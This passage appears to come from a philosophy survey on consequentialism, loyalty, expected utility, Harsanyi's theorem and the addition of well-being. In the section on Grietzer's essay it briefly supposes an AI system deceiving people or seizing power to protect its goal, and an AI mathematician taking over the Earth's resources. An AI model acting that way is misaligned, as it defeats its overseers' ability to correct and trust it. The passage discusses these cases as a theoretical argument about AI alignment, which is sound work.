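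Pettit's main argument for consequentialism is that it is simpler. Everyone agrees that some values should be promoted, such as prosperity or the safety of nuclear power stations. An engineer who refused to break a small safety rule at her own reactor, even to prevent two meltdowns elsewhere, would have a strange idea of nuclear safety. Consequentialists think every value should be promoted. Their critics need a second way of responding to values such as loyalty and honesty, and Pettit complains that they rarely explain why these values are special.

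Hurka's tentative answer is that *every* value may give us a reason to promote it and a separate, stronger reason not to destroy it. If knowledge is valuable, we have some reason to share information and a stronger reason not to tell lies. If a friend's knowledge matters more to us than a stranger's, it is worse to lie to a friend. This theory still has two principles where Pettit has one, but it no longer has to sort values into two groups, and it explains several moral rules that would otherwise have to be stated separately. The more confident we are that Nadia acted wrongly, the less the theory's extra complexity should count against it.

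### Juan, Linda and the extra trip

Sidgwick's point that utilitarians need not consciously aim at happiness also applies to love. Railton makes a similar point with a couple, Juan and Linda, who live in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week Linda sounds depressed, and Juan decides to make an extra trip. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village, which might have done more good, even counting Linda's low spirits and Juan's guilt if he stayed home.

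Juan visits Linda because he loves her. If someone asked him to justify their relationship, he would add that the world is better when people can be close in this way, and that nobody could be if everyone were always asking who needed help most. If he stopped believing this, he would try to live differently. Railton calls such a person a *sophisticated consequentialist*. As *The Alienation Objection* explains, he is committed to leading a life that is good by consequentialist standards, but not especially to *thinking* like a consequentialist.

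Railton accepts that the extra trip may still have been the wrong act, since another option would have done more good. But he argues that a man who could have stayed at home and sent the money might have been a worse husband and done less good over his whole life. So Juan may have the best character a consequentialist could want and sometimes act wrongly because of it.

Stocker had anticipated such replies and found them unconvincing. He thought that indirect strategies make sense for an economy, where each person's pursuit of her own interest may serve everyone's, but are less plausible in love. In his view, someone who comes to believe that her love needs a justification outside itself can continue only with something like self-deception. But Juan deceives nobody, and he can tell Linda what he believes about close relationships, which many spouses would not mind hearing.

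Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, instead locate the problem in the conditions on which a relationship continues. Juan may have the motives of a loving husband, but unlike most husbands, he would give up the marriage if he found that it did not serve the general good. Nearly everyone's commitments have conditions, though. A decent person would end a friendship with someone who turned out to be a murderer. So the objection has to be that the general good is the wrong sort of condition, which a consequentialist will deny.

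Pettit's later work gives promoters another reason to want reliable friends. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Robust Demands of the Good*, he now holds that what we value in a friend is a disposition to help that would persist if the situation changed. If so, Tom had no real friend even before the dinner, because Nadia's loyalty depended on who was at the table. Anyone who wants friendships to exist must therefore want there to be people who would keep Tom's secret.

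As with Sidgwick's promise-keepers, this supports the habit of loyalty but does not change the verdict on what Nadia did at the dinner. If her story has no other effects, a consequentialist who counts friendships equally must still say that she was right to tell it.

*The Alienation Objection* also describes a more direct strategy, on which caring about the general good consists of caring about each individual. A utilitarian Nadia would then care about Tom for his own sake, and about each stranger for theirs. This avoids Smith's coldness, but she would care no more about Tom than about the guest sitting next to him.

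### Bailey's answer to expressive theories

Bailey challenges the claim that rationality is a matter of expressing the right attitudes. Several paradoxes seem to support this claim, including one about friendship and one about blackmail, but he argues that economic and strategic thinking dissolves them.

Raz points out that many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to spend a month away from their spouse, though some of them would accept a job that took them away for as long and paid the same. If they were weighing companionship against money, the two offers should look alike. Anderson can explain the difference by saying that taking the stranger's money would express the wrong attitude to the spouse.

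One strategic explanation is that other people learn from the choice. Someone who takes the stranger's money shows that her company is for sale, which gives her husband reason to rely on her less, whereas someone who takes the job shows only that she wants to get on in her career. Since we benefit when people rely on us, refusing the money can be maximising, and so can a habit of feeling insulted by such offers.

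This explanation accounts for much of the behaviour, but it seems to depend on the attitude it was meant to replace. The husband minds what the choice reveals because he wants a wife who doesn't put a price on his company. If he only wanted someone who would turn up, he could ask for a deposit. Bailey could reply that people have these wants because relationships without prices have served them well, and that a utilitarian can count satisfying them like satisfying any other want. This would explain why a good utilitarian society contains people who would be insulted, but Anderson and Bailey would still disagree about whether the insult also reflects a truth about value.

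### Writing the friend into the outcome

We can also keep the instruction to maximise and change what makes an outcome good. On this view, Nadia's mistake was to rank outcomes by how many friendships they contain. If she had also counted the fact *that I keep faith with my friend*, and given it enough weight, the best outcome would have been the one in which she kept Tom's secret. Rewriting a moral view in this way is called *consequentialising* it.

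Hurka gives a reason for the extra weight. He thinks friendship consists mainly of caring about the good things in a friend's life, such as her happiness, knowledge and success. From a friend's point of view, these are worth more than the same goods in a stranger's life, because of the friends' shared history. He also holds that caring about something is worth less than the thing itself, for example a quarter as much.

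Suppose that, from Nadia's point of view, some amount of happiness is worth 4 in a stranger's life and 12 in Tom's. Her concern for Tom's happiness is then worth 3, and one stranger's concern for another's is worth 1. If she tells the story, the loss is 12 + 3 = 15. Two new friendships between strangers would add four instances of concern, worth 4 in total. It would take eight new friendships, worth 16, for the gain to exceed the loss from betraying Tom. Hurka accepts that the priority of present friends is not absolute.

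However, this result may not hold once we count the happiness that friendships bring. If each of the four strangers gains happiness worth 4, the gain rises to 16 + 4 = 20, and Nadia should tell the story. Hurka can still forbid her from telling it by adding a moral rule against betraying friends, which he takes to be stricter than the rule against betraying strangers. This is consistent with his claim that value calls only for promotion, because that claim allows other moral rules to limit how people promote value. But Nadia is then no longer required to bring about the most value.

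A thorough consequentialiser also puts the rule into the ranking, for example by giving any outcome in which Nadia betrays a friend a score of −1,000. This still permits her to betray Tom tonight if that would stop her from betraying two friends next year. If she ought to refuse even then, the ranking must give special weight to what she does *now*. With enough labels for persons and times, a ranking can match almost any moral view. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong, for example, counts as a maximiser who ranks every outcome in which she lies now below every outcome in which she doesn't.

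This preserves the formula "choose the best outcome", which some people will think worth keeping because it is odd to say that one should choose the worse of two outcomes. It also gives a convenient way to weigh loyalty against other things, or to ask how large a risk of betraying someone is acceptable. But the formula no longer rules much out, much like the sense of "utility" in which a hermit and a miser both maximise utility by definition.

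The formula also leaves nothing to maximise. If everyone should maximise happiness, they share an aim, and there can always be more happiness. Under the consequentialised theory, Nadia's aim is that *Nadia* keeps faith now, and Tom's is that Tom does. Nadia either keeps faith or does not, so there is no quantity for her to increase. Stocker saw this problem in the case of a lover who pursues the good of *this* relationship with *this* person. He thought this aim made the beloved irreplaceable but left it unclear in what sense the lover is maximising the good. The explanation also seems to run backwards, since we rank the outcome low only because we already think betrayal is wrong.

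Consequentialising has more content when the theorist restricts the labels. Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, allows that a consequentialist may count an act such as murder as bad in itself. She is still a consequentialist because she adds up the good and the bad, so she would have to accept one murder if it prevented more than one, whereas her opponent would not. On this version, the badness of betrayal can rule out Nadia trading Tom for two new friendships, but not betraying him to prevent two equally bad betrayals by other people.

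Whether consequentialising saves maximisation depends on which labels a theory allows in describing outcomes. If it allows "mine" and "now" without limit, the dispute between promoting and honouring reappears as a dispute about the ranking. If it forbids them, maximising remains a substantial doctrine, but the objection about Tom returns when enough betrayals by others are at stake. Bailey is wary of such fine distinctions, and warns that in cases like the paradox of friendship they invite charges of "desperate ad-hocery".

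### Grietzer on practices instead of goals

Peli Grietzer's 2026 essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, argues that rational people follow *practices* and do not have goals. A practice, such as mathematics, art or friendship, is a network of actions together with standards for judging them, in which doing well now tends to make doing well later possible. Good mathematics, for instance, tends to lead to more good mathematics. Grietzer's formula for acting within a practice is "promote *x* *x*-ingly", which means promoting mathematics by doing mathematics, and kindness by being kind. Nadia did not follow this formula, because she promoted friendship in an unfriendly way.

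Grietzer thinks practices depend on this restriction. Scientists who cared only about spreading the truth as they each saw it would have reason to use fraud, bribery and propaganda when these worked. Science makes progress because scientists mostly try to persuade each other with good research, which lets them correct each other's mistakes.

For general virtues such as kindness, the essay proposes giving each action two scores. The first is for how kind the action is, up to a ceiling of, say, 10. The second is for how much kindness the agent can expect to show in future as a result, up to a lower ceiling of, say, 3.

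| Action | Kindness now | Future kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very kind, with little effect on the future | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Slightly less kind, but good for the future | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruel, but as good for the future as possible | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent gives up a little kindness now for a large improvement later, but no amount of future kindness makes up for cruelty. Grietzer suggests that a fuller version could add a score for other people's kindness.

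An agent who follows this rule maximises the total in the last column, and Grietzer acknowledges that such behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. He reserves the word "consequentialist" for agents whose ranking of outcomes depends little on whether they themselves perform a given act. His claim that people have no goals is therefore about how they reason, and is compatible with representing their choices by numbers.

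The essay applies this to artificial intelligence. Developers want AI systems to be transparent and to accept correction. But a system whose goal was to be as transparent as possible over its lifetime might deceive people now, or seize power, to stop them making it less transparent later. Fixed prohibitions such as "never lie" may fail too, because a capable system could find ways round them. Grietzer proposes training systems to promote transparency transparently. He expects this disposition to be more stable than a goal, since each success reinforces the behaviour that produced it, but his argument is theoretical, not experimental.

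Grietzer himself raises the difficulty of saying where a practice ends. An AI mathematician is plausibly doing mathematics when it opens a programming console, but it is less clear whether it still is when it takes over the Earth's resources for computing power. Grietzer answers that the general virtues must govern every practice, so that the system gathers its resources kindly and honestly. The system's safety then depends on whether it has learned the right idea of kindness, and a system with a slightly wrong idea would promote the wrong thing in the wrong way.

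The formula can also forbid too much. Grietzer imagines a billionaire who will give $100 billion to mathematical research if the mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. He uses the case to show that the best mathematics and the most useful mathematics can differ. If Lurie applied the two-part rule to mathematical excellence, he would refuse, because long division scores close to nothing and the benefit to the future has a low ceiling. Most people would tell him to do the division. Nadia's choice has the same structure, since she would also be trading a poor instance of the practice now for more of it later, yet most people would tell her to keep quiet. The obvious difference is that her story wrongs Tom, while long division wrongs nobody, but "promote *x* *x*-ingly" does not distinguish the two cases.

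## The consistent chooser: how preferences yield a utility to maximise

Grietzer could describe people who follow practices as maximising expected utility because of a result that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. They showed that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number so that she always chooses the option with the highest average number, weighted by probability. This suggests a reply to the objection that music and friendship don't come in amounts. Anyone with consistent preferences already chooses as if she were maximising a number, so we don't need to think of value as an amount of something.

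### Four conditions on preferences

The conditions apply to *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. An outcome that is certain is a prospect with one entry. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a standard version of the axioms. For one person's preferences, they amount to this:

- *Completeness.* Given any two prospects, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
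- *Transitivity.* If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity.* Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C. Then some gamble between A and C gives a high enough chance of A that she prefers it to B, and some other gamble between them gives a low enough chance of A that she prefers B to it.
- *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she still prefers it after we mix the same chance of some third prospect into both.

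The theorem also assumes that when the prizes in a gamble are themselves gambles, she works out the overall probabilities and cares only about those.

### Ann's evening

Suppose Ann would rather go to a concert than have dinner with friends, and would rather have dinner than stay at home. To find out how dinner compares with the other two, we can offer her gambles in which she goes to the concert if she wins and stays at home if she loses. She chooses dinner over a 60% chance of the concert, but would give up dinner for an 80% chance. At 70% she is indifferent. If we give the concert a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, dinner has a utility of 0.7.

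These numbers put her options in the right order. Suppose she is also indifferent between the cinema and a 50% chance of the concert. Choosing between dinner and the cinema is then like choosing between a 70% and a 50% chance of the concert, so she prefers dinner.

The same numbers also give gambles a utility. If a coin toss decides between dinner and the cinema, independence lets us replace each with the gamble that Ann likes equally. She then has half of a 70% chance plus half of a 50% chance, or 60% overall, so the toss has a utility of 0.6, the average of 0.7 and 0.5. This averaging follows from the laws of probability and doesn't require us to assume that an evening contains any amount of pleasure.

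The method also covers outcomes outside the original range. If Ann is indifferent between the concert and a gamble with a 40% chance of a week in Rome and a 60% chance of staying at home, then the week in Rome has a utility of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 20 and add 10, the new numbers represent the same preferences.

| Outcome | 0–1 scale | 10–30 scale |
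|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 30 |
| Dinner | 0.7 | 24 |
| Home | 0 | 10 |

On the 10–30 scale, a 70% chance of the concert is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24, the same as dinner. Changing the scale preserves ratios of differences, so dinner is still 70% of the way from home to the concert, since 14 is 70% of 20. Ratios of levels do change, with the concert's number about 1.43 times dinner's on the 0–1 scale and 1.25 times on the 10–30 scale. The concert's number is also three times home's on the 10–30 scale, but that ratio depends on the choice of scale, so it is meaningless to say that the concert is worth three evenings at home. Ann's utilities form an interval scale, like Celsius temperatures. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, make the related point that a utility of 2 is meaningless until someone specifies the scale, just as a length of 2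 is meaningless without a unit.

This answers one version of the objection that maximising is incoherent. A concert, a dinner and a quiet evening offer different things. Ann has no common unit for music, company and rest, but she does not need one, because the risks she would take with one option to get another determine their utilities. However, she maximises utility only in the sense that the hermit and the miser both do, so telling her to maximise it does not tell her what to want.

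### People who break the axioms

The answer works only for people who satisfy the axioms. The graduate who cannot rank law and music violates completeness, so no single utility function represents her preferences.

Someone who ranks Haydn's life lexically above the oyster's violates continuity, because she would take any chance of Haydn's life, however small, over the certainty of the oyster's. Her view is extreme but coherent, and calling continuity a requirement of consistency does not refute it.

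Many people also violate independence, as in two famous choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between a million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people take the chance of five million. The two choices differ only in an 89% share of cases, where both options pay a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, this shared part should not affect which option people prefer.

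A defender of the axioms can say that these people have made a mistake and would change their minds if someone explained it. Some would, but others would say that winning nothing is worse when they could have had a million for certain. The defender could then count "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility. These people's choices would then satisfy the axioms, but the axioms would no longer rule much out, which is the same problem consequentialisers face when they count loyalty as part of an outcome.

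### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the argument has concerned one person's choices. In 1955 Harsanyi used the same axioms to argue that what is good for a society is a sum of what is good for its members. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Mill and Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took this summing for granted.

Harsanyi assumed that the axioms hold for each person's preferences and for those of an observer who judges what is better overall. He also assumed that the observer respects unanimity. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, if everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, so does the observer, and if at least one person also prefers it, the observer prefers it too. Economists call this the *ex ante Pareto* principle. It is "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the prospects turn out. The theorem is that we can choose a utility scale for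 each person so that the observer always ranks prospects by the sum of everyone's expected utilities.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose Bob ranks the three evenings as Ann does, but dinner is worth only 0.4 to him. The observer gives 1 to both of them being at the concert and 0 to both being at home. Suppose she also gives 0.5 to each outcome in which one of them is at the concert and the other is at home. We want to know what value the observer must give to both of them having dinner.

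1. Suppose Bob stays at home whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between dinner and a 70% chance of the concert, so the observer must be too. Dinner for Ann alone is therefore worth 70% of 0.5, or 0.35. By the same reasoning, dinner for Bob alone is worth 40% of 0.5, or 0.2.
2. Now compare two coin tosses. In the *joint toss*, both have dinner on heads and both stay at home on tails. In the *split toss*, only Ann has dinner on heads and only Bob does on tails. Each of them has an even chance of dinner in both tosses and is indifferent between them, so the observer must be indifferent as well.
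3. The split toss is worth the average of 0.35 and 0.2, which is 0.275. The joint toss is worth half as much as dinner for both. So dinner for both is worth 0.55, which is 0.35 + 0.2.

Harsanyi thought this supported utilitarianism because adding up people's utilities was no longer an extra moral assumption. It followed from consistency about risk and the principle that only individuals' interests count, not "the separate interests of a superindividual state". He had reached a similar result in 1953 by imagining a rational observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. This observer would maximise the average of everyone's utility, measured on her own scale, which for a fixed population is the same as maximising the total.

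The theorem does not make the observer impartial. She could have given 0.9 to Ann being at the concert alone and 0.1 to Bob being there alone, and still satisfied every assumption. The original version, as Mongin (1994) states it, required only that the observer be indifferent whenever everyone else is, which allows her to give some people's utility a negative weight.

People who value equality can object to the second step. The joint toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while the split toss always leaves one of them better off. An egalitarian may therefore think the joint toss is better, although neither Ann nor Bob prefers it. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject the ex ante principle.

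Greaves also cites doubts about whether the observer should satisfy independence, including one that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a drug. Giving it to one is as good as giving it to the other, so the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving it to one of them. But many people think the toss is fairer. Harsanyi's observer can judge the toss better only if she counts a fair procedure as part of the outcome, and respect for unanimity then requires that the fairness be good for someone.

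### What the numbers measure

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Harsanyi's theorems were "first acclaimed as pathbreaking", but Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to ethics. In his main objection, Sen grants the assumptions but questions the conclusion. Harsanyi's observer adds up numbers that represent people's choices between gambles, but the proof doesn't show that these numbers are the same as well-being, which is what utilitarians want to add up.

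To see how they could differ, suppose the concert gives Ann 100 units of well-being, dinner gives her 49 and home gives her 0. Suppose also that she is cautious and judges a gamble by the average *square root* of the well-being it might bring. The square roots are 10, 7 and 0, so she is indifferent between dinner and a 70% chance of the concert, as before. Now suppose Bob is just like her and the observer gives them equal weight.

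| Option | Total utility (0–1 scale) | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner for both | 1.4 | 98 |
| Concert for one, home for the other | 1 | 100 |

Harsanyi's observer chooses the two dinners, but a utilitarian who adds up well-being chooses the concert. The observer is a *prioritarian*, someone who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

The economist John Weymark later put Sen's objection in formal terms. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he explains that the objection rests on the claim that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is only ordinal. The figures 100, 49 and 0 represent Ann's preferences just as well as 1, 0.7 and 0 do, as long as we also change the rule for evaluating gambles. The rule is simpler on the 0–1 scale, but that does not make the scale a measure of how well her evening goes.

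People can also choose what is worse for themselves because they care about others. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, describes someone who expects a happy life but volunteers for a fatal mission to save his country from invasion. Adding up preferences that include concern for others can count some people's welfare more than once. If Ann cares half as much about Bob's welfare as about her own, and Bob cares only about himself, then the sum of their utilities counts Bob's welfare one and a half times and Ann's once. Ng concludes that a utilitarian should add up happiness instead.

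Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act like a utilitarian while refusing to use the word, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". As Greaves says, this misses Sen's point. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs a further premise, but they think the theorem is important even without it because it links risk to inequality. If Ann's caution is the right attitude to risks to her well-being, then the observer should be just as cautious about inequality between people. To get utilitarianism, Harsanyi must show that people should be neutral about such risks, so that a 50% chance of 98 units is exactly as good for Ann as 49 for certain. The further premise is called *Bernoulli's hypothesis*. Broome points out that it looks implausible at first, since many people think the certain 49 would be better for Ann.

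### Broome and Greaves on the missing scale

Broome responds by questioning whether there was ever a separate scale of well-being from which utility could differ. In a passage that Greaves quotes, he writes, "I doubt we have a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative". We may know that the concert is better for Ann than dinner without knowing how much better. If so, we can use gambles to *define* how much better it is. When an even chance of the concert or home is as good for Ann as the cinema, we say that the cinema is halfway between them. Bernoulli's hypothesis is then true by definition. Broome can still hold that a scale of preferences need not measure how well a life is going, because he applies the axioms to what is *better for* a person, which may not be what she prefers.

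Greaves argues that "well-being" had several possible meanings before decision theory, and that nothing settled which was correct. She compares it to the size of cube-shaped packages. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Someone who picks one of these meanings has not changed the subject. Physicists faced a similar choice after Einstein, when it turned out that "mass", as Newton's followers had used the word, could mean two different quantities. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague word precise and then showed that, given his assumptions, utilitarianism in the precise sense is true, though this leaves open how to weight different people.

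According to Greaves, Fleurbaey and Mongin instead add a separate measure of well-being to the theorem, along with axioms that force it to agree with utility. She objects that the new measure is only mathematics until someone says what it measures.

Greaves's defence limits what Harsanyi's theorem can show. If "well-being" was indeterminate, then so was the utilitarianism of Bentham and Sidgwick, and the theorem cannot show that they were right. Someone who preferred a different precise meaning of "well-being", such as the one that gives Ann 100, 49 and 0, could use the same theorem to show that utilitarianism is false. Greaves therefore has to argue that the scale based on gambles is at least as good as its rivals. She argues that it reflects how much each change matters because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, whereas a scale based on hormone levels or neuron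 firing might have little to do with how much anything matters.

Ordinary speech gives Sen some support. Ann might say that the concert would do her about twice as much good as dinner, but that she wouldn't give up dinner for a 60% chance of the concert. Most people would understand this as caution. But if her preferences between gambles *define* how much good each evening does her, she has contradicted herself. Greaves can allow that Ann is using "good" in one of its other senses. But when Sen's fictional spokesman was asked what his welfare numbers stood for, he could only say that they reflected his introspection, which doesn't show that everyone who introspects uses the same scale.

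### Ng's smallest noticeable steps

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng offers a scale that does not depend on gambles. Ng starts from the fact that people can't notice very small differences. A woman who likes two spoons of sugar in her coffee may be unable to tell 2 spoons from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, and yet prefer 2 to 1.9. Her indifference is not transitive, so the ordinary limits of her sense of taste are enough to make her violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

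Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit of welfare. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating these units as equal for everyone, and called this a first principle that nobody could prove. Ng derives this equality from the principle that if at least half of the people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the first is better for society. The idea behind this principle is that gains people notice should outweigh losses that nobody notices.

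Suppose two of four people gain slightly more than the smallest amount they can notice, and the other two lose slightly less than they would notice. Society is then better off. If instead the losses are noticeable and the gains are not, society is worse off. So if social welfare changes smoothly, there is a point in between where each gain and loss is exactly the smallest noticeable amount, or one unit, and society is neither better nor worse off. We can then make two such changes in a row.

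| Change | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob gain, Cat and Dan lose | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ann and Cat gain, Bob and Dan lose | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change makes society better or worse, so moving two units from Dan to Ann doesn't either. The same reasoning works for any two people, however well off they are. A unit therefore counts equally whoever has it, and social welfare is the unweighted sum. Harsanyi needed a further assumption to get equal weights, but Ng's principle supplies them. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) also use just-noticeable differences as a common unit, and argue that data on consumers' choices are enough to measure them.

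The majority principle is stronger than it looks. Suppose Ann can distinguish forty levels of enjoyment between terrible coffee and perfect coffee, while Bob can distinguish only four. On this principle, improving Ann's coffee from terrible to perfect does ten times as much good as improving Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, in the same way, a more sensitive person would gain more from the same rise in income. Ng could say that Bob does get less out of coffee. But perhaps each of Bob's four steps is bigger than one of Ann's, and the principle rules this out without argument. Greaves has a similar worry about one person's life. There may be many more noticeable steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if most people would say that the two improvements matter equally.

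Ng also argues from common sense that preferences differ in intensity. Most people would rather not be bitten by an ant, and would much rather be bitten by an ant than thrown into boiling water. Ng thinks the second preference is probably many thousands of times stronger. This is hard to deny, but people's choices between gambles would show it too, since nobody would accept more than a minute risk of the boiling water to avoid the ant. The example is good evidence against a purely ordinal view, but it does not help us choose between Ng's scale and Harsanyi's.

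If Ann could feel a hundred steps of happiness between home and the concert, and forty-nine between home and dinner, Sen's distinction between utility and well-being would have a clear meaning. Whether the two scales agreed would be a question of fact, and in Ann's case they would not. But a maximiser who adopts Ng's scale believes in a quantity of value, and so can no longer say that nobody needs to believe in one. They would also have to persuade people who value a concert for the music, or a dinner for the friends, that its worth lies in the number of steps of happiness it brings.

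## Adding one person's well-being to another's

Harsanyi's observer and Ng's society both add up numbers, but adding numbers doesn't show that the things they stand for have a sum. The economist Kenneth Arrow said he would like to be a utilitarian, and had no objection to adding up utilities if there was something to add. He asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?", a remark Nebel quotes in *Extensive measurement in social choice*.

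Many philosophers assume that different people's well-being can be added together. Derek Parfit wrote that a great many lives might together contain a greater sum of well-being, just as a vast heap of bottles might contain a greater mass of milk even if each held only one drop. We could measure the milk by emptying the bottles into a tank and weighing it. Lives have no obvious equivalent of the tank, so it is harder to say what makes it true that two equally good lives contain twice the well-being of one. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel considers four answers and finds that each depends on a disputed view about what is good.

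### Why lengths add

Two one-metre rods laid end to end reach exactly as far as a two-metre rod. Measurement theorists have worked out what an operation like this must be like for addition to represent it. Let *a*∘*b* be the rod we get by joining *a* and *b*. The five axioms of *extensive measurement* are these:

- *Transitivity* and *completeness.* These two axioms together mean that we can rank all the rods by length, with ties allowed.
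- *Weak associativity.* Joining *a* to *b*∘*c* gives the same length as joining *a*∘*b* to *c*.
- *Independence.* *a* is at least as long as *b* if and only if *a* joined to *c* is at least as long as *b* joined to *c*, whichever end *c* goes on.
- *The Archimedean axiom.* If *a* is longer than *b*, then for any rods *c* and *d* there is some number *n* such that *n* copies of *a* joined to *c* are at least as long as *n* copies of *b* joined to *d*.

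The last axiom ensures that no rod is infinitely longer than another. Suppose *a* is 11 cm long, *b* is 10 cm, *c* is 1 cm and *d* is a kilometre. If copies of *a* are laid end to end after *c*, and equally many copies of *b* after *d*, the row that starts with *c* gains a centimetre on the other with each pair of copies and catches up after 99,999 pairs.

If the rods satisfy all five axioms, and only then, we can give each rod a number *u* such that:

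- *a* is at least as long as *b* if and only if *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*), and
- *u*(*a*∘*b*) = *u*(*a*) + *u*(*b*).

The second line gives meaning to the addition of lengths. We can choose only the unit, so the result is a ratio scale. "Three times as long as *a*" means as long as three copies of *a* joined together.

The axioms also determine the zero point. An object is *null* if joining it to anything else makes no difference, and every additive scale assigns null objects the number 0. Objects that increase whatever we join them to get positive numbers, and objects that decrease it get negative ones. Some lives may get zero or negative numbers, although all rods get positive ones.

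The operation that combines things must also be a natural one. The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed that we could make almost any quantity add if we were free to invent the operation. For example, we could call diamond the "combination" of gypsum and topaz, because its Mohs number, 10, is the sum of theirs, 2 and 8. But putting gypsum and topaz together doesn't make diamond. Nebel leaves open exactly what makes an operation natural.

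Well-being has a sum if the things that are good for people can be joined in some natural way that satisfies the five axioms. Anyone who thinks careers in law and music are incomparable will doubt completeness. Nebel accepts completeness and transitivity, and thinks most of the problems are with independence and the Archimedean axiom.

### Calling a level zero

If we already have an interval scale of well-being, it seems easier to get a total by setting some level as zero and counting lives above it as positive and lives below it as negative. Broome, among others, has proposed this.

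Temperature shows why setting zero at an important point is not enough to make sums meaningful. The Celsius scale puts zero at the freezing point of water, but freezing water does not have zero temperature. The readings for three rooms at 10 °C add up to 30, and those for two rooms at 16 °C add up to 32. In Fahrenheit, the three rooms have the larger total, 150 compared with 121.6. Both scales are correct, but each sum only adds up distances from a chosen zero. If the readings were levels of well-being, our choice of zero would decide whether the three lives or the two contained more of it.

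A defender of this method therefore has to show that lives at the chosen level really have zero well-being. Philosophers and economists have proposed several levels:

- a life whose existence makes the world neither better nor worse,
- a life that never gets better or worse as it goes on,
- the level that lives approach as they get shorter and shorter,
- the value of never existing,
- the worst life in any of the outcomes under consideration.

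Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that a life could be better for someone than never existing, yet not good enough that adding it would improve the world.

The last proposal leads to strange choices, as Nebel (2021) shows in *Utils and Shmutils*. Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives. A government can give each of them 1 unit of well-being or give Bob alone 3. The government gives priority to the worse off by adding up the square roots of people's well-being.

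| Where zero is | One unit each | Three units for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| At their present level | √1 + √1 = 2 | √0 + √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| 100 units lower | √101 + √101 ≈ 20.10 | √100 + √103 ≈ 20.15 |

If their present level is the worst available option, the government helps both. If the government could also make both of them 100 units worse off, zero would move down by 100 units and the government would help only Bob, even though nobody wants the added option.

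In extensive measurement, the null objects fix the zero, so we don't have to choose one. But to use it, we first need a way of joining lives, or parts of lives.

### Stretches of a single life

Stretches of a life can be joined end to end, as the first five minutes and the next ten make up the first fifteen. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues joined stretches in this way to measure one person's pleasure and pain, and Nebel extends the method to everything that is good for people. Some stretches don't fit together, since nobody's life could begin with Joan of Arc's last moments and continue with part of the rock guitarist Jerry Garcia's childhood. But we can look for two other stretches that are just as good and do fit. The sum of your well-being and mine is then the value of one long life that starts with a stretch as good as your whole life and continues with a stretch as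 good as mine.

Independence now implies that we can judge each stretch of a life without asking how it fits with the others. Many people disagree, because they think a life that starts badly and ends well is better than one with equally good parts in the opposite order. A woman might also spend years working to become an astronaut and then become one. If we replace those years with equally good years in which she has no interest in space, her life as a whole may be worse, because her time in orbit no longer fulfils an ambition. Independence also rules out other things people care about, such as learning from mistakes, variety, and how good a life is at its best moment or at its end.

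The Archimedean axiom has a different drawback. It implies that for any wonderful life, however long, enough barely worthwhile time would be better, as McTaggart concluded about the oyster-like life. We can give up this axiom and still add values. *Higher Values and Non-Archimedean Additivity* (2007) represents values by sets of ordered pairs of numbers instead of single numbers. In a simple version, we rank pairs by their first number and use the second only to break ties. A life that scores (3, 0) for higher and lower goods then ranks above one that scores (0, 1,000,000), and the two lives together score (3, 1,000,000).

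This doesn't help someone who thinks that only a large amount of the higher good beats any amount of the lower. Independence still holds, so Jensen's result applies. If the wonderful life divides into a million equally good moments, each moment must be better than any amount of barely worthwhile time.

A hedonist might accept the drawbacks of independence. If only feelings matter, the astronaut's ambition matters only because of the satisfaction it brings, and we can count that satisfaction when she feels it. But it would be surprising if adding my well-being to yours depended on each person's well-being adding up over time. Someone could believe that a population has a total well-being and still think that a person's well-being over a whole life is more than the sum of their well-being at each time.

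### Lives side by side

We can combine whole lives into populations, which avoids dividing lives into parts. We then need a property of populations that grows in the right way when we combine them.

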